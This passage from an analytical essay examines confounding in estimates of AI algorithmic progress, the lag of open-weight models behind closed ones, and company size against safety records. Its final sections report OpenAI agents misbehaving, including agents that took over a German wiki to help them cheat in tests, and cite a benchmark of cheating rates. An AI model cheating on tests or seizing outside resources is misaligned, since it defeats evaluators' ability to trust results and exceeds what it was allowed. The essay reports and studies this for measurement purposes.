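Suppose s is positive. Developers with unusually large datasets then have a low loss for two reasons, and the analyst credits both to the data. Since datasets also grew over time, this exaggerated effect of data takes up too much of the improvement from year to year and leaves too little for algorithms. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives an estimate of g, whose error is:

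$$\hat g - g = -(g + c)\,\frac{s}{V + s}$$

Progress and data growth are both positive, and V + s is positive unless s is extremely negative. The error therefore has the opposite sign to s. The analyst understates progress if better algorithms are correlated with more data, and overstates it if they are correlated with less.

The two errors differ in size. With invented values of g = 0.5, c = 1 and V = 1, the estimate is 0.2 when s is 0.25 and 1.0 when s is −0.25. A negative s also shrinks the denominator, which makes the overstatement larger.

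Whitfill's simulation shows the same asymmetry. He took the real dataset sizes and years from Ho and colleagues' data, set true progress at 45% a year, and generated algorithm quality at random with a chosen correlation to dataset size. Across 1,000 simulations at each setting, progress appeared to be 16.5% a year with a correlation of +0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. These figures depend on how much algorithms differ within a year, which Whitfill had to guess, and he warns against taking them too seriously.

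The simulation cannot show which sign is right, so Whitfill looks for a hint by comparing two estimates of β. Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues found 0.04 in the observational data. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so a value nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says the two values could differ for many other reasons.

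His own equations suggest that selection cannot explain the whole difference. To bring β down from 0.37 to 0.04, s/V would have to be about −0.89, and the yearly coefficient would then be too high by about 0.33c. Ho and colleagues estimated that coefficient at 0.036, so if datasets grew by more than about 11% a year, the corrected figure would be negative, meaning that algorithms had been getting worse. Datasets grew much faster than that. Among the models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested, Pythia (2022) was trained on about 0.3 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and Llama 3 8B (2024) on 15 trillion. The simplified equation may not fit real models well, but if it does, something else must account for part of the gap.

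Ho and colleagues had already noticed the difference and offered an explanation based on scale. Scaling laws from two well-known sets of experiments disagree about how quickly loss falls with compute, and Ho and colleagues' estimate is close to the slower one. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 operations, a range in which the two laws have similar slopes, so they could hardly tell a small exponent from a large one with their data. They also added E to their preferred equation to check whether omitting it had lowered the exponents, and found very similar values.

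The ninefold figure also concerns only the productivity of data, which Ho and colleagues could not estimate well on its own. Their estimates for data and for parameters tend to err in opposite directions, so the combined halving time of eight months is more reliable than either part and need not be wrong by a factor of nine. The objection is still valid, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that compute grew as algorithms improved in their data, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Whitfill recommends running experiments, or studying an outside event that changes a company's compute without changing its algorithms.

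### Comparing models within one family

A later estimate avoids part of Whitfill's problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, using the method behind Epoch's index. They then related capability to training compute F:

$$\text{capability} = k \ln F + b$$

Here k is the gain from more compute with the same algorithms and data, and b is the quality of those algorithms and data. They estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models rather than from all models at once. The four models in each family share the same algorithms and data, so differences in algorithm quality between companies cannot distort the estimate. They then used k to calculate b for each frontier model and measured how fast b rose.

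| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times (7 to 50) |

The average k is 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The 2024 estimate corresponds to a factor of about 2.8. Because k is a denominator inside an exponential, small differences in k between families change the factor a lot. All three families come from one company, and its k may not hold for others.

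The method separates the amount of compute from everything else, but b still combines the effects of architecture, data and the later stages of training. It also includes the effect of practice for the tests, because the capability score comes from benchmarks. The newer method therefore addresses Whitfill's objection to the slope, but not the objection about test practice from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. The 2024 estimate used loss on ordinary text, so it avoids the problem of test practice but is still open to Whitfill's objection.

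The choice of models can change the answer even more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16 to 60 times a year from 2023 to 2025, with later training included. The method draws a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong copy attributes the result mainly to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people believe that the developers of these models used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker algorithms. If so, the models are examples of the negative correlation in Whitfill's model, and progress looks very fast when the first efficient model matches one of them. The commenter accepts that this catching up is real but treats it as separate from progress among the most efficient models.

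### Changing one component at a time

Experiments can avoid both objections. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models on the same text and changed one component at a time. Since they chose the compute and data, neither a company's strategy nor practice for a test could affect the comparison.

Most of the changes they tried saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings would give a factor of 21.7, but the changes together reduced compute by only a factor of 7.9 because the improvements overlap. Adding other researchers' rough estimates for better data and for innovations outside these tests brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

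Most of the missing factor appeared when they varied the size of the models. They compared the Transformer, the architecture introduced in 2017 that most language models now use, with the LSTM, an older design. As compute C grew, the part of the loss that training can remove fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the Transformer. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a Transformer needs an amount proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), so its saving grows as:

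$$C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx C^{\,0.28}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. In the experiments, the advantage was about 8 times at one level of loss and 29 times at a lower one. If this trend continues up to a typical large compute budget of 2023, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data, which also matters more at larger scale, reduces it by a further factor of 3.7. With the remaining improvements, the total reduction is a factor of about 3,360.

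This is much closer to 22,000, but the largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the result relies on extrapolating the curves by a factor of roughly 100,000 in compute. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed at a point inside the experimental range, so the experiments cannot rule out the original estimate. Taken at face value, they imply that efficiency grew by a factor of 2.1 a year, compared with 2.8 in the observational data. That is a much smaller correction than Whitfill's tentative factor of nine.

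If better algorithms save more compute at larger scales, dividing the credit between compute and algorithms becomes partly arbitrary. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a new design that saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 at 10^25. Suppose a company adopts the design and also increases its compute from 10^20 to 10^25 operations. It ends up with the same model whichever change it makes first, and together the changes are equivalent to 400,000 times the original compute. If the company changes the design first, the design contributes a factor of 1.1 and the extra compute about 364,000. If it adds the compute first, the compute contributes a factor of 100,000 and the design 4.

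The choice of baseline causes a similar problem. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. The compute behind notable models has risen about fourfold a year, so an apparent trend of steady invention may partly come from using more compute on one old invention. Davidson thinks companies largely avoid this distortion, because they probably measure their progress every few months instead of against a decade-old design.

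For their small models, Gundlach and colleagues separate the effect of architecture from those of data and compute, which none of the observational studies can do. They did not test different datasets, so the contribution of data remains an open question. In other researchers' comparisons, most historical web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though a factor of ten has been claimed for one newer dataset. The Gundlach study also stops at 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

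### What a company can see

Companies know how much compute they used and how good their algorithms were, while outsiders have to guess both. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published a record of the company's pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high.

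Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that many of these models used far less than 10^26, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. He also clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply there points out that the statement covers most, but not all, of the year's Claude models, so the largest may have used more.

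These figures support the basic observation without any regression. Epoch's estimates for closed models from 2025 reached 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so some frontier models of 2026 probably used less than a fifth as much compute as the largest model of 2025.

They also point to a source of error in the outside estimates. In Ho and colleagues' 2025 equation, an analyst who overstates a model's compute will understate its b. If the compute estimate for a new model were five times too high (an invented figure), b would be too low by 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, which is nearly a year of progress at their estimated rate. Overstating every model's compute by the same factor would leave the trend unchanged, but if the overstatement grew over time, progress would look too slow. Whitfill's comparison of exponents suggests the opposite error.

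Kaplan's conclusion differs from that of the 2024 study, in which larger models and datasets accounted for 60 to 95% of the gains in performance. Both can be right, since the study only covers the period up to 2023 and Kaplan is describing recent years at one company. They also use different measures, because capability reflects reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, while pretraining loss does not. A fall in loss can come from better architecture, better data or more compute, so the published curve does not show how much each contributed.

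Even a company that knows all its own figures may not be able to divide the credit cleanly. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, include this effect in a model in which spending on compute leads to better algorithms. Whitfill's earlier objection runs the other way, from the quality of algorithms to the choice of compute. If both are right, the relationship is one of simultaneity:

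compute for research → algorithm quality → compute for training

A company could train its best model with modest compute, but much of that efficiency might come from the compute it used for experiments. These regressions include only training compute, so they would understate the total compute used to develop the model.

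## Open weights and capability

Open-weight models trail closed ones by every recent measure. Openness could cause this lag, or developers could be choosing to release the weights of their weaker models. Developers who choose their compute after seeing how good their algorithms are may also decide whether to release a model's weights after seeing how good the model is. The lag could also result from differences in developers' budgets.

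### How long the lag is

Epoch's index fits a whole table of benchmark scores with one equation:

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. All the values come from a single fit, which can place two models on the same scale even if they were evaluated on different benchmarks. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

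Epoch AI measured the lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model so far and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. To judge this, Epoch randomly redrew the benchmark scores many times, refitted the index each time, and counted the open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. This rule gives the four-month average lag. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. If Epoch had required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag would have been six months.

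Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the gap, from October 2025, was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, averaged over the period since January 2023. The newer figure lies inside that interval and comes from a slightly different method, so the two estimates do not show that the gap has widened.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones differ partly because analysts measure the lag on different days. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so the average lag over all days is longer than the average over release days.

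For hacking skills the lag seems to be somewhat longer. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai as the best open model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, that summer. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four months on 70 short tasks and almost seven on longer simulated attacks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. It trusts the result from the long attacks less because it has only a few of them and because a model can get stuck on one if it lacks hacking skill or if it loses track of a long plan.

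The choice of benchmark matters even more. One analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the time from when a closed model first passed a given score to when an open model did. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on the private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. The most likely reason is that developers of open models train harder for public tests or fail to remove leaked questions from their data. Epoch suspects the same and thinks its own figure may be too low as a result.

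Some of the difference could have other causes. Testers often run Chinese open models through third-party hosts to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower a model's score. All three reasoning benchmarks in the analysis were private, so open models may be weaker at reasoning rather than at unfamiliar questions.

Even the direction of the trend is in dispute. In that analysis, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the lag on the Artificial Analysis index peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to two to three and a half months. These starting points are a month apart, but single releases move the lag so much that a trend over a year or two depends heavily on where it begins.

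### Lost revenue

Publishing weights may shrink a company's training budget, because any cloud company can host the model and undercut the developer. Prices fit this account. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on tasks that both models always solved. But a model can also be cheaper because it takes less computing to run.

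Closed developers also see how people use their models, while open developers receive no usage data from people who download a model and run it privately. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could train directly on user feedback, and treats the long-run contest between open and closed models as a question of economics more than of ability.

Free outside work on an open model could have the opposite effect, since the developer can use other people's fault reports and training recipes in its next version. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure this with 62 pairs of successive open models from five companies. They used a quality scale from 0 to 1, on which the average model scored about 0.25:

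$$\text{next quality} = 0.51 \times \text{quality} + 0.0005 \times \text{outside developers} + 0.03 \times \ln(\text{size}) + \dots$$

Having a hundred more outside developers is associated with a next model that is 0.05 better. That would be a large benefit, but the estimate is imprecise, and a company whose models are improving quickly for other reasons may attract more developers. Every model in the sample is open, so the equation compares popular open models with unpopular ones and cannot show whether the benefit outweighs the lost revenue.

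How much revenue a company loses by releasing its weights depends on its business. Jamison and Yu quote a 2024 statement by Meta that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Meta makes its money from advertising, so openness should cost it much less than it would cost OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Publishing what is already behind

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b two days before it released a much stronger closed model. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), OpenAI approved the release partly because gpt-oss was behind frontier models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5. If so, the model's low score was a reason to release its weights. The commentary reports OpenAI's reasoning secondhand and opposes keeping open models behind the frontier, but the timing of the two releases supports its account.

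The same commentary describes Meta's retreat from openness in the summer of 2025. Meta had long argued for open models at the frontier. It then delayed its largest, Llama Behemoth, and suggested it might not publish future "superintelligence" models, citing "novel safety concerns". In April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed model. A sceptic would say that a company with a strong model has a commercial reason to talk about safety. Either motive would lead a company to keep its strongest models closed, so the correlation doesn't depend on which one was real.

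Economists have tried to work out when opening a model pays. In Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, a developer has a model with performance α₀ and chooses how open to make it, from ω = 0 (closed) to ω = 1 (fully open). A specialist company then adapts the model and raises its performance to α₁, which is also the total revenue. Without regulation, the developer's profit is:

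$$U = \big(\epsilon\,\omega + \delta\,(1-\omega)\big)\,\alpha_1 - \alpha_0\,\omega - c\,\alpha_1(1-\omega)$$

The developer's share of revenue from a closed model is δ, and ε is the value of the reputation it earns from an open one. Running a closed model costs c per unit of performance, and preparing a model for open release costs α₀. The specialist can do almost nothing with a closed model, but adds (1 − c)/2 to a fully open one. The profits at the two extremes are therefore:

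$$U_{\text{closed}} = (\delta - c)\,\alpha_0 \qquad U_{\text{open}} = \epsilon\left(\alpha_0 + \frac{1-c}{2}\right) - \alpha_0$$

If we hold δ fixed, full openness beats full closure only when the model is weak enough:

$$\alpha_0 < \frac{\epsilon\,(1-c)}{2\,(1+\delta-c-\epsilon)}$$

The specialist's contribution is the same size however good the model was to begin with, while the revenue the developer gives up grows with performance. Even when Qiu and colleagues allow partial openness and let the two companies bargain over δ, they find that the developer generally moves towards a closed model as α₀ rises.

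The result assumes that a better model costs more to open, though it also holds without that cost if δ is greater than c + ε. A more serious limit is that the developer has no rivals, so its model can be weak or strong but cannot trail another. Qiu and colleagues leave competition between developers to later work. They compare their result with the public record, in which weaker models are more open, but this is the correlation we are trying to explain, and the other explanations fit it too.

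Jamison and Yu do include the frontier. In their model, a company whose model has quality q, when the best has quality q̄, pays the following cost for openness O:

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\,O^2 + \mu\,e^{-z(\bar q - q)}\,O$$

The second term stands for the sales that a company gives up by opening a model close to the frontier. To see what it does, suppose that each unit of openness brings a fixed benefit B, smaller than μ. The company then opens its model only if it is far enough behind:

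$$\bar q - q > \frac{1}{z}\ln\frac{\mu}{B}$$

Jamison and Yu assume this penalty in their economic model, so it is not a finding, although they cite Habibi (2025), in which the incentive to open does fall near the frontier. Their main result is that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They attribute the rest to the long-run value of a better next AI model. This follows only if companies choose openness to maximise profit and the economic model includes every benefit they care about. A company that opened its models to weaken a rival would be counted in the equations as investing in its future.

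If being behind leads developers to release their weights, and releasing them improves their next model, then capability and openness affect each other, a problem called simultaneity. A plain comparison of scores would then make openness look worse for capability than it is.

### Compute, country and funding

Comparing models from the same company removes most differences in country, funding and staff. Alibaba and OpenAI each released an open and a closed model within a few months of each other in 2025, and Epoch AI has scores and compute estimates for all four.

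| Company | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B (July): 145.8 points, 4.8 × 10^24 operations | Qwen3-Max (September): 144.9 points, 1.5 × 10^25 operations |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b (August): 140.8 points, 4.9 × 10^24 operations | GPT-5 (August): 150.0 points, 6.6 × 10^25 operations |

OpenAI's closed model scores nine points higher than its open one, while Alibaba's closed model scores no higher than its open one. The Alibaba comparison is rough, because Epoch's interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 140 to 159 points and the open model was built for reasoning. Still, the company with the larger gap in scores also has the larger difference in compute between its models. Comparing models within a company cannot test the argument about lost revenue, because the same income funds both models.

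Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the clearest case of an open model with a frontier budget. Epoch AI estimates that the model, released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, against 2.7 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading closed model of the time. Epoch rated the two as level until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. So an open model can reach the frontier if someone pays for it, and a company near the frontier does not always keep its model closed.

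Country is harder to deal with. Most of the best open models come from China, where developers have less access to advanced chips:

openness ← country → compute → score

Chinese models might therefore trail American ones even if openness had no effect. But the best American open models trail too. On 3 December 2026, Raschka found that the best Chinese open model was three months behind the closed frontier and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. If only access to chips mattered, the American open model should be ahead of the Chinese one. The richest American companies probably save their best work for closed models, while several leading Chinese developers publish theirs. A US rule of November 2026 that limits Chinese companies' use of chips abroad could help separate the effects of chip access and openness, since it changes compute without changing anyone's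 policy on weights.

### Unreleased models and distillation

All of these estimates leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score privately before any public model did, in which case the true lag would be longer than the measured one. Delays in publishing open weights bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish the weights only at the end of the month, and Raschka counts the wait as part of the lag.

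Closed models can also raise the scores of open ones. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model gains some of the strong model's skill without its developer repeating the research that produced it. This is interference, because one company's progress changes another company's outcome.

A simple formula shows what this does to a comparison. Let P be the score that an open developer would reach alone, C the closed model's score, and d the share of the difference that distillation makes up:

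$$\text{open score} = P + d\,(C - P)$$

With invented values of P = 40, C = 60 and d = 0.5, the open model scores 50 and the gap is 10 points. If the closed company improves its model to 80, the open score rises to 60, although the open developer has become no better at research. If the closed company had never existed, the open model would have scored 40. The measured gap of 10 is therefore half the difference between what the two companies can do by themselves. We also cannot infer from it how good models would be if every company published its weights, because then no company would be in the position of today's closed leaders.

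A closed company that is behind can use distillation as well as an open one can, so distillation narrows the gap between leaders and followers whatever their release policies. Closed developers can also learn from open models by studying the published weights for free. Outsiders can distill a closed model only once they can query it, so followers that rely on distillation should trail each closed release by some delay. But a follower working independently on a smaller budget would also lag, so the lag alone does not show how much copying takes place.

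### Companies that changed their policy

The explanations differ in what they predict when a company that has published its weights decides to stop.

| Explanation | Prediction when the company closes its models |
|---|---|
| Openness loses revenue | Its later models gain on the frontier, once the extra income has paid for training |
| Weak models get opened | It closes when it expects a strong model, and closing does not improve the model |
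| Compute or funding drives both | Its lag changes only if its resources change |
| Closed models go unreleased | Its measured lag may grow, because it can now hold its best model back |
| Distillation | Its rivals' scores change, because they can copy its answers but no longer have its weights |

Meta has now changed course twice. After the closed Muse Spark, it published a small open model in August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). In October it published the weights of the much larger Muse Spark Open. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports Meta's statement that the model had received extra safety training and met the thresholds of its internal risk framework.

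The next table gives the time between each model's release and that of the first closed model from another company to score at least as high. The first three rows use Epoch's scores and don't account for uncertainty. The last row is a lower limit from Raschka's figures. Muse Spark Open cannot have scored higher than Ergo, which led the American open models in December, and a closed model had reached Ergo's score by 9 June.

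| Meta's model | Release | Policy | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Open | 71 days |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | Open | 205 days |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | 62 days |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Open | At least 128 days |

The lag almost tripled from Llama 3.1 405B to Llama 4 Maverick while Meta's open-weights policy stayed the same, so openness cannot account for the change. Training compute might, since Epoch estimates that Maverick used only about a seventeenth as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Meta did not release Behemoth on schedule, and a finished Behemoth might have done better.

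The lag then fell sharply with the first closed model, Muse Spark, but the timing doesn't fit the argument about lost revenue. The model was already strong on the day it came out, before Meta could have earned anything by selling access to it. Meta had also founded a new laboratory in 2025 and hired many researchers from its rivals, so its resources changed along with its policy. Epoch has no compute estimate for Muse Spark, so outsiders cannot say how much of the gain came from a bigger budget.

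Meta's record partly fits the idea that companies open their weaker models. Meta kept closed a model that was two months behind the frontier and released the weights of one that was at least four months behind. But it also released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which was close to the frontier. And it began to move away from openness when its latest public model was far behind, which is the opposite of what we would expect if trailing companies open their models. The idea fits individual models better than companies, and it requires assuming that Meta expected its next model to be strong.

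OpenAI's change was smaller. It published gpt-oss, its first open language model in about five years, but kept selling its best models, and in May 2026 its GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score listed in Epoch's table. We would expect this if gpt-oss was open because it was behind the best models. The release is a weak test of whether openness makes a company lose its lead, because OpenAI gave up little revenue. A company that depends on model sales and publishes the weights of its best model would be a better test.

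A change in release policy can also move the averages without making any model better. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that the gap between the best American and Chinese open models shrank by roughly half in a single week, mainly because of Muse Spark Open. If Meta had kept that model closed, American AI would have been just as capable, but American open models would have looked much further behind.

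## Company size and safety record

People often claim that larger AI companies have better safety records because they can afford more safety work. Whether their records are better depends on how "size" and "safety record" are defined.

Size could mean staff, revenue, computing power, number of users or the size of a parent company, and these measures rank the companies differently. Google, Meta and Alibaba employ far more people than Anthropic or OpenAI, but most of those people do not build AI models. xAI may be the largest developer by training compute, judging by Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. Different kinds of size could also affect safety in opposite ways, since more staff can run more tests, but more users means more chances for something to go wrong.

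A safety record can be an expert grade, a count of incidents or a rate of bad behaviour in tests, and OpenAI's looks very different depending on the measure. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, ranked OpenAI second of nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests that the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of 20 models. But Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Someone who saw only that count might think OpenAI was one of the most dangerous developers.

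### Expert grades

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators range from scores on safety benchmarks to the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy. Seven outside reviewers studied the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, where an A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F nothing. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the domains:

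$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6} \bar g_d$$

Here ḡ_d is a company's average grade in domain d. All domains have equal weight, so the four indicators on governance count for as much as the ten on information sharing. Within a domain, each reviewer decided which indicators mattered most.

| Company | Overall score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Large technology owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
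| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | None |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | None |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | Google |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | Meta itself |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | Alibaba |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | None |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | None |

These scores give little support to the idea that having a large owner makes an AI company safer. Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud average 1.40 and the other six companies average 1.21, but the second group includes xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Counting xAI among the companies with large owners lowers their average to 1.21 and raises the other average to 1.32, which reverses the result. Comparisons within one country do not support the idea either. The two highest American scores belong to companies without a large owner, and in China Alibaba Cloud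 scores almost exactly the same as the much smaller Z.ai.

A company's ranking also depends on the domain. Meta is well ahead of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai in Risk Assessment, which covers how companies test their models for dangerous abilities, but behind both in Current Harms, which covers benchmark results, safeguards and real incidents. One reviewer marked Meta down for child-safety problems that had led to a $375 million jury finding. A company with few young users would have had less opportunity to cause such harm, however careless it was.

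The institute chose the companies largely by their position on the Arena leaderboard on 11 April 2026 and their continued investment in frontier models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and it kept DeepSeek although no DeepSeek model was in the top ten at the time. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia develop models and are among the largest companies in the world, but none is in the index.

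Choosing companies for the index by capability could bias a comparison of large and small companies in either direction. A small developer that spends heavily on safety may have too little money left to reach the top of a leaderboard. The small companies in the index would then be those that spent nearly everything on capability, and being large would look better for safety than it is. But a small developer may also need exceptionally good staff to reach the top, and if those people are also good at safety work, being large would look worse for safety than it is.

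A bigger problem is that the grades depend on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it must take companies' official reports as truthful. A large company with many lawyers and policy staff may produce better documents without having safer models:

size → documentation → grade ← safety practice

Reviewers disagreed about how to judge DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral on whistleblowing, because there was little public evidence. Some found nothing to evaluate, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported any retaliation. xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is also hard to interpret, because this was the first edition for which it did not answer the institute's survey, and answering is one of the 37 indicators.

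Openness is another possible confounder. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, all major publishers of open weights, take four of the bottom five places. Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that Mistral complained that the method penalises open-source work, and argued that businesses using its models can add the safety controls they need. The complaint has some basis, since one indicator covers whether a developer stops users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, and stopping them is very hard once the weights are public. But the removal of safeguards is a real risk of open weights, so a low grade for it may be fair. Axios adds that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. A panel with other priorities might have given less weight to plans for controlling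 future systems, the domain in which no company did well.

### Why a safer company can report more incidents

Counting incidents avoids the panel's judgement, but it introduces exposure, the amount of use in which a harm could have occurred. On average:

$$\text{reported incidents} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm per use} \times \text{chance of a report}$$

Only the middle term measures product safety. The other two probably rise with a company's size, because large companies have more users and attract more journalists and lawsuits. The two companies in the next table are invented.

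| Invented example | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in a year | 1,000 million | 50 million |
| Harms per million uses | 2 | 10 |
| Harms | 2,000 | 500 |
| Chance that a harm is reported | 10% | 2% |
| Reported incidents | 200 | 10 |
| Reported incidents per million uses | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Company A is five times safer per use than Company B but has twenty times as many reported incidents, because its products are used twenty times as often and the harms they cause are five times more likely to be reported. Dividing reported incidents by the number of uses corrects for the difference in use but not the difference in reporting, so the two companies look equally safe. Company A also causes four times as much harm in total, so a regulator might reasonably inspect it first, although a customer should prefer its products.

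We can work out how much safer a large company must be to have fewer reported incidents. Suppose that exposure grows in proportion to size S, that harm per use falls as S^−a, and that the chance of a report rises as S^b. Then:

$$\text{reported incidents} \propto S^{\,1-a+b}$$

The incident count falls with company size only if a is greater than 1 + b. Even if b is zero, meaning size has no effect on reporting, a company ten times larger must be more than ten times safer per use to have a lower count. A positive correlation between size and incidents is therefore compatible with large companies being much more careful.

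In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) argues that missing data on exposure are the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, but people may also be using them more, or detecting and reporting more of the failures. Regulators can find out both how many crashes self-driving cars have and how many miles they drive, but for chatbots and most other AI products, nobody outside the company knows the number of uses.

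Even if the volume of use were known, analysts would still have to choose a denominator. Santoro suggests that in a hospital, one could divide adverse outcomes by the number of outputs from an AI system, the number of decisions in which a clinician responded to an output, or the number of patient visits in which any AI was active. A single stay can produce hundreds of outputs that no doctor sees, so a company whose software runs constantly in the background would look much safer per output than per visit. Showing that AI caused the adverse outcomes would also require a comparison with care that did not use AI.

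### How disclosure creates a record

How likely an incident is to be reported depends partly on the company. In September 2026, OpenAI published six cases of misbehaving agents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It was also introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In early October, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that more cases would follow but that none was as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). Ten days later, the company published four more, including two it called "critical" and had not found or disclosed until months after they happened.

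A chart of cases by publication date would show OpenAI's agents getting much worse in September and October, although most of the events took place in May and June, before the policy changed. Before that change, OpenAI officials had known for weeks that the company's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it to help them cheat in tests, but did not disclose this until after Reuters reported it, according to the technology outlet CTech. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Without one, two companies' case counts may differ because the companies disagree about what to report.

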